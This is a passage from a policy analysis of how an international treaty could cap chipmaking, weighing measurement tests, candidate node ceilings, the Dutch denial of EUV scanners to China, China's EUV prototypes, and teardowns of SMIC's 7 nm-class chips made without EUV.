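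Patel and colleagues infer from this layout that the fabs share tools. SMIC could easily send a partly finished 7 nm wafer across the bridge for the steps that need restricted tools and then bring it back, while the tools stayed in the building that had imported them. A treaty inspector who checked only whether each building's equipment matched its declared purpose could miss this, because many of the same tools also make 28 nm chips.

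Besides the bridge, which is the most visible example, Patel and colleagues describe Pengjin, a company not on the Entity List that was building a cleanroom across the street from a listed maker of advanced logic chips. Suppliers could also deliver tools to a warehouse, and the buyer could later move them to any fab.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to treat a physical connection between buildings as a warning sign. If wafers can pass between an advanced fab and an older one, the bureau treats the two as one facility unless the exporter can show that the older fab does no advanced work. This guidance covers SMIC's bridge but not an unconnected fab across the street, even though workers can move wafers between the buildings in sealed containers.

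A ceiling that covered every fab in the country would remove much of the problem, because the older fab would have no lawful advanced fab to supply. The problem would return if the treaty exempted sites such as research lines or military fabs. Patel and colleagues recommend treating all fabs in China as interchangeable and assuming that nobody can control how a tool is used once it is in the country. The Iran deal handled a similar problem more simply, by allowing enrichment at only one site. A chip treaty could also define a breach as performing any step on a wafer destined for chips that exceed the ceiling, wherever the step took place.

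The December 2024 revision also included a monitoring scheme for older fabs, which let suppliers sell less advanced equipment to certain restricted companies that were not making advanced chips. The supplier had to notify the bureau 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the equipment was not making advanced chips. A supplier that learned the fab had switched to advanced production had one business day to report it. Only one company qualified at first. A treaty could use the same schedule, but it would also need inspectors, because a supplier may not know what a customer does between visits.

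### Choosing what to measure

A node name is the easiest test for a fab to apply, because the fab always knows which process it is running. The US therefore extended the 16/14 nm line to orders placed with foundries (contract chipmakers) worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that customers could misstate a chip's performance, and that a foundry might be unable to tell from the design file. An earlier warning sign, based on whether a chip had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), missed smaller chips that were still powerful enough to need a licence. The bureau therefore told foundries to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, was a restricted AI chip. Foundries could overcome the presumption if a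 trusted designer or packaging company vouched for the chip, or through limits on the chip itself. A revision in force since 19 November 2026 narrows those options, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The approach relies on the foundry reporting honestly. Under a treaty ceiling, the foundry would itself be under inspection and its government might want it to hide the truth, so inspectors would need evidence they could check themselves.

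A treaty could define the ceiling by **transistor type**, since an inspector can cut a chip open and see whether its transistors have fins. The US also uses this test in its limits on AI chips themselves, which depend partly on processing performance divided by die area. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts only the area of dies made with non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the figure by adding a large planar die to the package.

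Transistor type and node name do not always match. Intel's 22 nm process uses fins, which Gao and colleagues report as 34 nm high, so it is non-planar and crosses the US threshold despite its name. TSMC's 20 nm process is planar and is permitted under both the transistor-type and node-name tests, even though it needs double patterning to print wires about 64 nm apart. A fab could therefore practise multipatterning at 20 nm without meeting the US definition of an advanced fab.

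**Metal pitch** fits the physics better, because a fab that stays above 80 nm, the practical limit of a single immersion exposure, does not need multipatterning for its wiring. A metal-pitch limit alone could miss advanced features in other layers. Intel's 22 nm process has wires no closer than 80 nm, but its fins are 60 nm apart, which one immersion exposure cannot print. A treaty could reduce this problem by limiting the tightest pitch in any layer of a logic chip, including its fins and gates. Metal pitch can also make a process look more advanced than denser rivals, as it does for SMIC's N+3 process, whose wires are 32.5 nm apart.

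**Transistor density** comes closer to what matters for computing, because it reflects the size of whole circuits as well as the spacing of one set of lines. The DRAM revisions support using it alongside pitch, since designers can make cells more compact without printing finer lines. But the result depends on which standard cells the inspectors choose and how they weight them. If chipmakers stacked logic dies, the parties would also have to decide whether to count density per die or per unit of package area.

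The remaining option is to base the limit on **machine capability**. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute argue that export rules should depend on what a lithography tool can do. They say current rules rely heavily on the process or use that a buyer declares, so a Chinese company can buy a machine for 28 nm production and then use it to print 7 nm chips. They propose thresholds based on a machine's wavelength, aperture, overlay accuracy and use of immersion. Regulators could check these specifications before a sale without having to prove what the buyer intended. Fedasiuk and Torres would apply the rule to whole countries, so that a shell company could not get around it, and extend it to the servicing of machines already delivered. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also restrict equipment across China, but by category of tool.

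The companies that make the tools would bear most of the cost. ASML's sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. Fedasiuk and Torres expect friction with the Netherlands and retaliation from China. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) adds that ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Tokyo Electron would lose sales, while US chipmakers and AI companies would gain from weaker Chinese competition. A treaty would need the support of the Netherlands and Japan as well as the states whose fabs it limited.

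Buyers might also import components and assemble the machines themselves. Fedasiuk and Torres think this would be much harder than buying a complete machine, and they would extend the controls to vital components later. Patel and colleagues consider components more urgent. They complained in 2024 that the controls covered EUV scanners but not the Zeiss optics inside them, and estimated that fewer than 100 critical components needed restricting.

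Machine capability gives a treaty only two clear dividing lines. One is between EUV and immersion scanners. The US defines EUV as light with a wavelength between 5 and 124 nm, which would cover ASML's 13.5 nm machines and future ones that used a somewhat different wavelength. The other is between immersion scanners and "dry" ones, which have no water under the lens. A 28 nm ceiling falls between these two lines, so restrictions on machines can't enforce it without checks on a fab's output.

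### Candidate ceilings at 65, 28 and 16/14 nm

Each of the three possible ceilings in the table would permit the named generation and anything older. The last is looser than the US threshold, which treats 16/14 nm chips as advanced. Wire pitches vary between companies, so the table gives typical values.

| Ceiling | Tightest wire pitch | Lithography needed | Products still possible | Products lost |
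|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | about 180 nm | Dry scanner, one exposure | Power chips, many car controllers, LCD drivers, basic phones | Newer car controllers, OLED phone displays, modern smartphones |
| 28 nm | about 90 nm | Immersion scanner, one exposure for the wiring | Most car electronics, OLED drivers, Wi-Fi, smartphones like those of 2013 | Current smartphones and laptops, the most capable driver-assistance computers |
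| 16/14 nm | about 64 nm | Immersion scanner, double patterning | Smartphones like those of 2015, capable laptops, many driver-assistance computers | The fastest and most efficient phones and laptops |

**A 65 nm ceiling** would let the treaty ban immersion scanners as well as EUV. Dry scanners using 193 nm light reach an aperture of about 0.93, which gives

0.28 × 193 nm / 0.93 ≈ 58 nm, a pitch of about 116 nm

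That is more than fine enough for 65 nm chips. The transistors that switch power in chargers and electric cars would be largely unaffected, because they handle high voltages and gain little from finer features. The controllers that run a car's engine, brakes and windows could also still be made, although carmakers would have to redesign those already made at 40 or 28 nm. Phones would be affected most. The iPhone 3GS of 2009 ran on a 65 nm processor, but a modern phone also needs finer processes for its modem and the chip that drives its OLED display.

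Multipatterning would remain a problem even under this ceiling. Double patterning on a dry scanner could in principle reach a pitch of about 58 nm, which is finer than the wire pitch of most 16/14 nm processes. Aligning the cut masks would be difficult, but a treaty that banned only immersion machines would not guarantee that fabs stayed at 65 nm.

**A 28 nm ceiling** preserves far more of the civilian economy. Gao and colleagues define "legacy" chips as those made at 28 nm or larger, and list medical devices, industrial equipment, computers and fighter jets among the uses of these chips. The iPhone 5s of 2013 had a 28 nm processor, so a country could still make a usable smartphone, though with a slower processor and shorter battery life than today's phones.

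The treaty could set this ceiling at a minimum pitch of 80 nm. Typical 28 nm wiring, with a pitch of about 90 nm, would comply with some margin, while the pitch of 16/14 nm wiring would be well below the limit. A limit on pitch would work better here than a ban on using two masks for one layer, because some 28 nm processes already use a second mask to cut gate lines to length.

**A 16/14 nm ceiling** would restrict consumer products the least. The iPhone 6s of 2015 used processors of this generation, Intel sold 14 nm laptop chips for years afterwards, and Tesla put a 14 nm chip in its driver-assistance computer in 2019. But fabs would still use double patterning every day, so they would keep the equipment and staff for it. If a country left the treaty, its fabs would need to refine a technique they already used, while 28 nm fabs would have to introduce it first. This ceiling would also leave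 the most AI compute in place.

How much consumers lose depends on which states the ceiling covers. If it covers only some, people in those states can still import phones and laptops from the others. If it covers every state, manufacturers would have to go back to older chips in those products. Imported AI chips and chips that a state rents abroad would each need their own limits. The US found Chinese companies using chips in third countries, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) was meant to address.

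The 80 nm line looks like the best compromise for logic chips because it spares most products outside phones and computers and requires no multipatterning in the wiring. Memory would need its own thresholds. DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm has lines 36 nm apart, so an 80 nm limit on memory would limit computers to the DRAM of around 2010. If the treaty exempted ordinary memory and restricted only HBM, memory fabs would keep using immersion scanners and multipatterning every day. A state could then train engineers there for a breakout in logic, or pass logic wafers through the memory fab, as SMIC could with its bridge.

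## The denial of EUV machines to China since 2019

The nearest thing to an EUV ban so far is the Dutch government's refusal to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. The refusal grew out of a Chinese customer's order for one machine, priced at $150 million. Press reports identified the customer as SMIC. The Netherlands gave ASML a licence to ship the machine in 2018, and the United States then tried to stop the delivery.

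US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. US rules allowed Washington to require a licence for many foreign products if American parts made up more than 25% of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and, one source told Reuters, found that it fell below the threshold. US officials then tried to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale, and defence officials from the two countries met several times. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block it, and in July Rutte received a US intelligence report on what might follow if China got the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

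The Dutch government needed no new law to withhold EUV machines from China. IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* notes that EUV was already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty countries coordinate export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member decides on its own licences, so the United States could not veto the sale and had to persuade the Dutch government. Dutch agreement was enough because no company outside the Netherlands could have supplied the machines. If Nikon had not given up its own work on EUV machines, the United States would have needed Japan's agreement too, and the Dutch and Japanese governments could each have objected that the other country's company would take the business.

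### What is hard to copy

An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin as they fall through a near vacuum. One pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and emits the light. The latest commercial machines do this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

Getting enough light took most of the development time. ASML's 2010 prototype produced 1 watt of light, enough for chipmakers to experiment, but it exposed wafers very slowly. Volume production began at 250 W in 2018, when a machine could expose 125 wafers an hour. TrendForce (2026) puts current light sources at 600 W and about 220 wafers an hour.

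The mirrors matter as much as the source. The German company Zeiss makes them from more than 100 layers of material, and even a good EUV mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that hits it. The light bounces about eleven times on its way to the wafer, counting the mask, so

0.70¹¹ ≈ 2%

of it arrives. If each mirror reflected only 60%, the share would fall to about 0.4%, and the scanner would need more than five times the source power to work at the same speed. The mirrors must also be smooth and well aligned enough to print features a few nanometres across.

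Below the mirrors, a stage carries the wafer and positions it to within nanometres. Ordinary scanners float their stages on a cushion of air, but an EUV stage works in a vacuum, so magnets have to hold it up instead.

A state that obtained a complete EUV scanner would still have to learn to keep it running, which takes constant attention. ASML keeps engineers on call around the clock near its customers' fabs, and these local teams solve about 95% of problems. In 2025, ASML earned €8.2 billion, a quarter of its revenue, from servicing and upgrading customers' existing machines.

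ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told TechCrunch in *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet on his company's monopoly* (2026) that 80% of an EUV machine already existed in the company's earlier products. Developing the EUV light alone still took 20 years.

### China's attempt to build its own

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and was many times the size of ASML's machines. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and in August 2026 *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described it as a prototype that had produced no chips. The government's target for the first working chips is 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

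The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. Former ASML engineers did much of the work, some under false names. China's wider drive to recruit chip experts from abroad offered signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. The team instead salvaged parts from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer, and used export-restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. The prototype's weakest point is its optics, because the team has struggled to obtain anything like Zeiss's mirrors. A state institute in Changchun built the optical system that got the prototype working, but that system needs much more refinement.

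Other Chinese groups are working on the light source. Asia Times reports that a team under Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, converted 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, compared with a commercial standard of 5.5%. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology vaporises tin with a laser and then passes an electric discharge through it. Chinese media report that this method produces about 100 W, though some analysts doubt that it can produce much more.

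In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex, founded two years earlier, showed an EUV light source at an industry fair in Shanghai. HardverFokusz's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives its output as more than 15 W, from a 1,000 W laser with a conversion efficiency above 2%. Those figures are consistent, since 2% of 1,000 W is 20 W. But they come from the company's product page, and EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) cautions that the unit on display may not have been the model described there.

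| Light source | Year | EUV power |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, first prototype machine | 2010 | 1 W |
| ASML, start of volume production | 2018 | 250 W |
| ASML, laboratory demonstration | 2025 | 1,000 W |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | reported 2025 | about 100 W |
| Langdao Silex | 2026 | over 15 W |
| ASML, commercial machines | 2026 | 600 W |

Langdao's source has one-fortieth the power of ASML's commercial ones. If throughput fell in proportion from the 2018 figures, a scanner built around it would expose seven or eight wafers an hour. No chipmaker could compete at that speed, but a government that wanted advanced chips at any price might accept it. Running nonstop for a year, such a scanner could expose about 66,000 layers, enough for roughly 5,500 wafers with a dozen EUV layers each. However, Langdao lists continuous operation of only a little over 100 hours, and Tom's Hardware's *China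 startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that a light source is only one part of a scanner.

People who expect China to succeed soon stress that it is following a proven route. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who once worked at ASML, told Reuters that the project was "no doubt" feasible and that only the timeline was in question. *厚度决定速度* ("Depth determines speed"), a Chinese essay published by TMTPost, attributes Langdao's quick progress to its foundations, not to individual genius. Langdao says it is already developing a more powerful source, and its staff expect to mass-produce light sources in three to five years. Development tools have also improved. ASML expects AI models to cut one simulation used in designing its source from 24 hours to seconds, and a competitor could use similar methods.

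ASML's history gives reason to doubt that China will commercialise EUV soon. IO+ counts 18 years between ASML's first demonstration machine in 2001 and its commercial machines in 2019. At that pace, Shenzhen would reach commercial production in 2043. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade other countries that export controls are pointless. He says that China announced a DUV machine several years ago and that he has yet to hear of it in mass production. CNAS also warns that Beijing tends to overstate such breakthroughs, and puts commercial viability at 2030 at the earliest.

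Fouquet is even more dismissive. Liang and Chen's headline in the trade paper DIGITIMES, *ASML CEO claims China's EUV lags by 8 gen*, sums up his view. But both he and Langdao have a financial interest in their claims, since he sells machines and Langdao is trying to raise money.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different milestones. A few working chips around 2030 would fit both the insiders' forecast and the sceptics' doubts about a commercial machine. Volume production also needs a brighter source, better mirrors and machines that run for months, and could easily take until the mid-2030s. If the insiders are right, the denial will have kept China from making EUV chips for at least 11 years after the licence lapsed. Meanwhile, China has turned to making advanced chips on immersion scanners.

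### Denying one state and binding all

Export denial left every other customer free to buy EUV machines. ASML had sold roughly 300 by the end of 2025, and those sales indirectly helped China by funding improvements that showed Chinese engineers which approach worked and by creating a pool of experienced staff for China to recruit. China had also not promised to forgo EUV, so the Shenzhen project breaks no agreement.

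A treaty that bound all states would close both the Shenzhen project and the fabs' EUV lines. ASML would lose its reason to keep improving the machines, and the supply of parts and trained people would gradually shrink. That should make a ban more durable than denying the machines to China, as long as inspectors could find a hidden project. This might be hard, since staff worked on the Shenzhen project for years before the press found out.

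The harder problem is that breakout times would be very unequal. If the treaty only required machines to be switched off, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could restart theirs, perhaps within months if they had kept the spare parts and the engineers, while China would have to finish developing its own. China would therefore have good reason to insist that the others dismantle their machines, as Iran had to remove centrifuges, but they would then be giving up an advantage they now have without any treaty.

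### Who would have to stop

Five companies use EUV for most of the world's advanced logic and memory:

| Company | Products that use EUV |
|---|---|
| TSMC | Logic at 5, 3 and 2 nm |
| Samsung | Logic from 7 nm down, and recent DRAM |
| Intel | Processors on Intel 4, Intel 3 and 18A |
| SK Hynix | DRAM since 2021 |
| Micron | DRAM since 2025 |

Other companies are also acquiring EUV machines. Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese company, received its first in December 2024. Bits&Chips reported in October 2026 that Terafab, Elon Musk's chip-factory project, would receive one in mid-2027.

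Logic chips depend on EUV more than memory chips do. Nvidia's H100 and the data-centre processors that followed it are all made on TSMC processes that use EUV, as are the main chips in recent high-end phones. DRAM makers can use immersion multipatterning instead. Micron relied on it until 2025, several years after its Korean rivals had adopted EUV, and still makes the memory dies in its HBM4 stacks on an older process without EUV. A ban would raise the cost of HBM and slow its improvement but would not end production.

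Idling the machines would cost far more than the machines are worth. Reuters gives a price of about $250 million per scanner, so 300 would be worth about $75 billion. TSMC alone had revenue of about $122 billion in 2025, and around 60% of its wafer sales came from its 5 nm and 3 nm generations. On those figures, it would lose roughly $70 billion a year, minus whatever it could earn by making older chips in the same buildings. Its customers would lose more. TechCrunch put the AI infrastructure spending of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google at over $600 billion for 2026, and much of that buys equipment built around EUV chips.

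Chipmakers could move some layers to immersion scanners, but they would have to redesign the chips and find capacity for multipatterning on scanners already in use. They would need years of notice to do this in an orderly way, and during those years they would get better at multipatterning, which treaty negotiators might also want to limit.

### Wording a ban

A ban on "13.5 nm lithography" would cover every EUV scanner that ASML has sold. It would not cover all the other ways to print very fine features:

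| Method | How it works | Progress | Covered by "13.5 nm"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-electron laser | A particle accelerator supplies EUV light to scanners | xLight has yet to build its source | Yes, if the light is 13.5 nm |
| Shorter EUV wavelengths | Light near 6.7 nm | Laboratory research | No |
| X-ray | An accelerator supplies X-rays | Substrate has shown test patterns | No |
| Electron beam | A beam draws the pattern without a mask | Routine for making masks, too slow for mass production | No |
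| Atom beam | Helium atoms pass through a patterned mask | Lace is developing it | No |
| Nanoimprint | A stamp presses the pattern into the resist | Canon has sold machines since 2023 | No |

In spring 2026 Fouquet called Substrate, xLight and Lace "ideas, not competition today", according to *ASML Determined Not to Become Chip Industry Bottleneck*. That seems fair for now. Substrate, a San Francisco company, has raised more than $100 million and wants to produce chips by 2028, but printing a few sharp images is much easier than manufacturing at high volume and low cost with nanometre alignment. xLight, which has some US government funding, is designing a light source for ASML's scanners. Fouquet said it "still has to be built and proven", according to AIChief.

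Nanoimprint and electron beams are further along, and China is working on both. Canon's imprint machine makes lines 14 nm wide without a complex light source or lens. But the stamp touches the wafer, so dirt and wear cause defects, and aligning one layer with the next is difficult. In 2025 the Chinese company Prinano announced its own imprint machine, and Zhejiang University presented an electron-beam machine that draws lines 8 nm wide. The beam traces every line in turn, so the machine is slow and suits research and small batches. A state that left the treaty might accept such slow methods for a few critical layers and print the rest on immersion scanners.

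A treaty could avoid naming a wavelength and limit what the machine can print. The Wassenaar list already does some of this. It covers scanners that use wavelengths shorter than 193 nm, as well as imprint machines that can make features of 45 nm or less. For other scanners it sets the same 45 nm limit and calculates the resolution with the formula for a single exposure, fixing k1 at 0.35. For an immersion scanner that gives

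0.35 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

so the machine passes, even though in practice it resolves 38 nm. In 2023 the United States changed the constant in its own rule to 0.25, which brings the result down to 36 nm and puts the same scanner over the line. As with the half-pitch test for DRAM, a change in the calculation was enough to move the line.

A limit on feature size alone would also ban machines that a treaty should permit. Mask makers use electron beams to write masks for older chips, and would need an exemption. Negotiators could exempt slow machines by banning only those that print below a stated feature size on more than a few wafers a day. Many slow machines together could equal a production line, so the exemption would also need to limit how many are allowed.

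### Research and parts

Some EUV equipment does not print chips. Hefei Lumiverse, a Chinese company, sells a desktop EUV source for inspection and research, and IBS Electronics' *China Shrinks EUV* (2025) reports that at least one 14 nm production process uses it. Chen's *Hefei-based Lumiverse reveals current status of EUV technology in China* (2025) reposted a news article whose headline described the device as making 14 nm chips, which could easily lead readers to mistake it for a scanner. A ban on all EUV light would stop such tools, but a ban on scanners alone would leave them legal, and engineers could use them to test resists, mirrors and masks for a future machine.

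ASML's customers exposed their first wafers with 1 W of EUV power, so a power limit low enough to prevent practice with printing would also affect inspection tools. The treaty could instead allow EUV sources at declared sites but forbid connecting them to optics that project a mask pattern onto a wafer. Engineers could still improve the source, the part that took ASML longest to develop.

The case for covering components is stronger. The Dutch kept every complete machine out of China, but the Shenzhen team still built a prototype partly from salvaged parts. ASML buys about 80% of its materials and parts from suppliers, who are too numerous for inspectors to watch, and industrial lasers and vacuum pumps have many other uses. Projection mirrors are the best candidate for control because very few companies can make them, they take months to produce, and the Shenzhen team has not matched them.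 A treaty could require Zeiss and any later maker to account for every set, including those in retired machines. It would also need rules for second-hand equipment, since an online auction in China was selling older ASML lithography machines as late as October 2025.

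## SMIC's 7-nanometre chips made without EUV

SMIC has produced three generations of 7 nm-class chips without an EUV machine. They are the best evidence of how advanced a state's chips could be under an EUV ban that left it with immersion scanners, and of how much the ban would increase scanner time and cost and reduce yield.

### From 14 nm to N+3

SMIC reported its first significant revenue from 14 nm chips at the end of 2019. These were its first chips with fin-shaped transistors (FinFETs). In 2020 the company's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, said its next process, N+1, would shrink logic circuits by 63% compared with 14 nm. TechPowerUp reported that he also ruled out EUV for N+1 and its immediate successor.

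The first known chip made with SMIC's N+1 process was for mining Bitcoin. 3DTested's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech* dates the first shipments to July 2021. The process became public only in 2022, when TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study how they were made, examined a mining machine and published *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. A fab under a treaty ceiling could also sell banned chips for a year before outsiders noticed.

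A mining chip is an easy first product because it repeats one calculation and needs little memory. A phone processor is much harder to make. In September 2023 TechInsights found SMIC's second 7 nm process, N+2, in the Kirin 9000s, the processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes N+2 as the first process without EUV from a Chinese foundry that the firm had seen support a complete phone processor with its on-chip memory. The third process, N+3, arrived in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030. Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (2026) calls the Kirin 9030 the most advanced chip made in China at its launch.

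| Process | First known product | Date | Time since the last step | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | Early FinFET chips | End of 2019 | – | about 33 |
| N+1 | Bitcoin miner | July 2021 | about 1.5 years | 89 |
| N+2 | Kirin 9000s | September 2023 | just over 2 years | about 93 |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030 | Late 2025 | just over 2 years | 113 |

The N+1 density comes from *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones, 2022), and the 14 nm figure is derived from it using Liang's 63%. The N+2 figure is the N+3 density scaled down for cell size, since Ahmad and Wagner found that cells are 18% smaller on N+3.

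On these figures, the first step multiplied density by 2.7 in about a year and a half. The next two together added 27% and took more than four years. The first step was easier partly because TSMC had already developed a 7 nm process without EUV, in 2018. According to Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, SMIC had effectively the same tools that TSMC and Intel used for their 7 nm-class chips. TSMC then moved to EUV, while SMIC had to keep using immersion scanners.

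Analysts disagree about how closely SMIC followed TSMC. TechInsights' first images suggested a close copy of TSMC's process, and TSMC had already sued SMIC twice for copying its technology. But Jones points out that N+1 had looser pitches than TSMC's 7 nm process, and some design features that TSMC adopted only in its second 7 nm generation. A state attempting the same step without an existing process to study would probably need longer.

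SMIC has also fallen further behind TSMC. N+1 came about three years after TSMC's first 7 nm chips. N+3 has roughly the density of N6, which TSMC planned to have in volume production by the end of 2020, about five years before the Kirin 9030.

The year and a half SMIC took to go from 14 nm to N+1 is only a rough guide to how long breakout from a 16/14 nm ceiling would take. SMIC was already working on N+1 while it brought 14 nm into production, and TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* gives the interval as two years. SMIC could also buy most foreign equipment and hire former TSMC engineers, while a state that had just left a treaty might be unable to do either.

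### What the teardowns found

In June 2026 Ahmad and Wagner published measurements of N+3 taken from the Kirin 9030 Pro. They cut thin slices out of the chip and examined them with a transmission electron microscope, which forms an image by sending electrons through the slice. They cut some slices across the fins and others across the gates, because each direction shows different wires. They did the same with the Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes for MediaTek on N6. TSMC uses some EUV on N6, so comparing the two chips shows what is needed to reach a similar density with and without EUV.

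Engineers number wiring layers upwards from the transistors, starting at M0. The finest layers of the two chips compare as follows:

| Layer | N+3 pitch | N6 pitch | Likely method on N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 30–32 nm | 34 nm | SAQP |
| M0 | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | SAQP |
| M1 | 38 nm | 57 nm | SADP |
| M2 | 40 nm | about 40 nm | SADP |
| M3 | 44 nm | about 40 nm | Double patterning |
| M4–M6 | 80–82 nm | Varies with the design | One exposure |

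Ahmad and Wagner infer the patterning methods from the chip's dimensions. Wires 32.5 nm apart are too close together to make with SADP on an immersion scanner. The M0 wires also alternate in width between about 21.5 and 24 nm, the kind of unevenness that two rounds of spacers produce.

The fin pattern was harder to work out. In the processor cores, the gaps between groups of fins alternated between 78 and 88 nm, which could have come from an unusual pattern with two different spacings. A cut that they thought showed graphics circuits had actually landed on an adjacent block of memory. The memory's fins repeated in a different sequence, and a single set of mandrels 128 nm apart, divided by four, accounted for both sequences.

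By the same arithmetic, SMIC has little room left. M1 has a pitch of 38 nm, so with SADP the scanner has to print mandrels at a 76 nm pitch, the finest ASML specifies for its NXT:1980Di. Any tighter M1 would need quadruple patterning. The mandrels for the fins and M0 have much coarser pitches, 128 and 130 nm. Even a dry scanner could print them, although it would have trouble aligning the cut masks that follow.

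The two processes both have a gate pitch of 57 nm, but SMIC's cells are 228 nm high and TSMC's are 240 nm. That 5% difference accounts for all of SMIC's lead in density, 113.4 million transistors per mm² against 107.7 million.

TechInsights had assessed N+3 less favourably six months earlier. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that remains well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The two firms agree on that but differ on where SMIC made progress. According to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, TechInsights saw little improvement in the fins and gates and attributed the progress to the wiring. Ahmad and Wagner measured a 9.5% reduction in gate pitch from N+2, which is not negligible, but the wiring changed most in their measurements too, with M0 shrinking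 by 19%.

Neither teardown proves that SMIC did without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner say their images can distinguish double from quadruple patterning but cannot show which wavelength of light was used. Abt, writing about N+1 for TechInsights in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, likewise says that an analyst can measure a chip's structures and identify its materials but cannot tell which tools made it. The evidence that SMIC had no EUV is ASML's sales records and the heavy multipatterning, which a company with EUV machines would have little reason to use. Inspectors therefore could not enforce a ban on EUV machines by examining finished chips alone and would need access to the fab.

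### Finer wires than Intel's

SMIC's M0 wires are about 10% closer together than those in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are made on its 18A process and have an M0 pitch of 36 nm. Ahmad and Wagner, who make this comparison, call it cherry-picked.

M0 wires are short and connect terminals inside a single cell, while the layers above carry signals between cells. A finer M0 helps only if those layers have enough capacity. Intel could also have used a finer pitch, since 18A supports 32 nm, but it built Panther Lake mostly from larger, faster cells. With its densest cells, 18A would fit about 184 million transistors per square millimetre, and N+3's density is 38% lower than that.

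Narrow wires resist current more than wide ones. On N+3, the M0 trenches taper more towards the bottom than those in the layers above, and more of the barrier material lining them collects there, which leaves less room for copper.

The finished chip also performs much worse than its rivals. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much per watt. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations old, and some from the more advanced TSMC process that Apple uses. But even the fast core of Apple's M1 from 2020 is 57% faster than Huawei's at similar power. An AI data centre that ran on N+3 chips would likewise spend more on electricity for the same work.

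### Density without finer printing

SMIC gained much of its density by changing how it lays out cells. Chipmakers call this design-technology co-optimisation because cell designers and process engineers adjust their work to each other.

One method is to use fewer fins per transistor. Early fin transistors had three or four fins side by side, and those on N+3 have two. This reduces the height of the cell, but each transistor can drive less current. SMIC makes up some of the loss with taller fins, which are about 9.5 times as high as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. Tall, thin fins are harder to make without defects.

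Another method is to move the contact that connects a gate to the wiring. Chipmakers used to place it to one side, over insulating material, so that a small misalignment would not short the gate to the rest of the transistor. On N+3 the contact sits directly above the working part of the transistor, which saves the space at the side. TSMC does not use this technique, called contact over active gate, on N6.

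A third saving comes from narrowing the gaps between cells. Neighbouring cells need an electrical break between them, which used to take up two gate pitches. N+3 and N6 both use a single diffusion break, which takes up only one. But a transistor's behaviour then depends more on what sits next to it, so designers need accurate software models to account for this.

SMIC used such methods on N+1 to move up roughly a generation in density without printing finer wires. Jones found that N+1's gates and wires were no closer together than those on TSMC's 10 nm process. But a cell on N+1 was only 6 wires high, compared with 8.25 on TSMC's process. At the same pitches, that change alone would fit 8.25 / 6 ≈ 1.38 times as many cells into the same area.

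A fab could still use all these methods under a treaty that capped only the pitch. A ban on fins would rule out the first.

### Scanner time and wafer cost

Multipatterning takes up scanners first. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that N+2 needed more than 60 lithography steps, about 40 of them critical. ASML rates its fastest scanner of the type SMIC could buy at 330 wafer exposures an hour. Patel and colleagues halved that figure, because a difficult layer needs more light and SMIC's machines were older. If all 60 steps ran on such scanners, then

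165 exposures an hour / 60 exposures per wafer ≈ 2.75 wafers an hour

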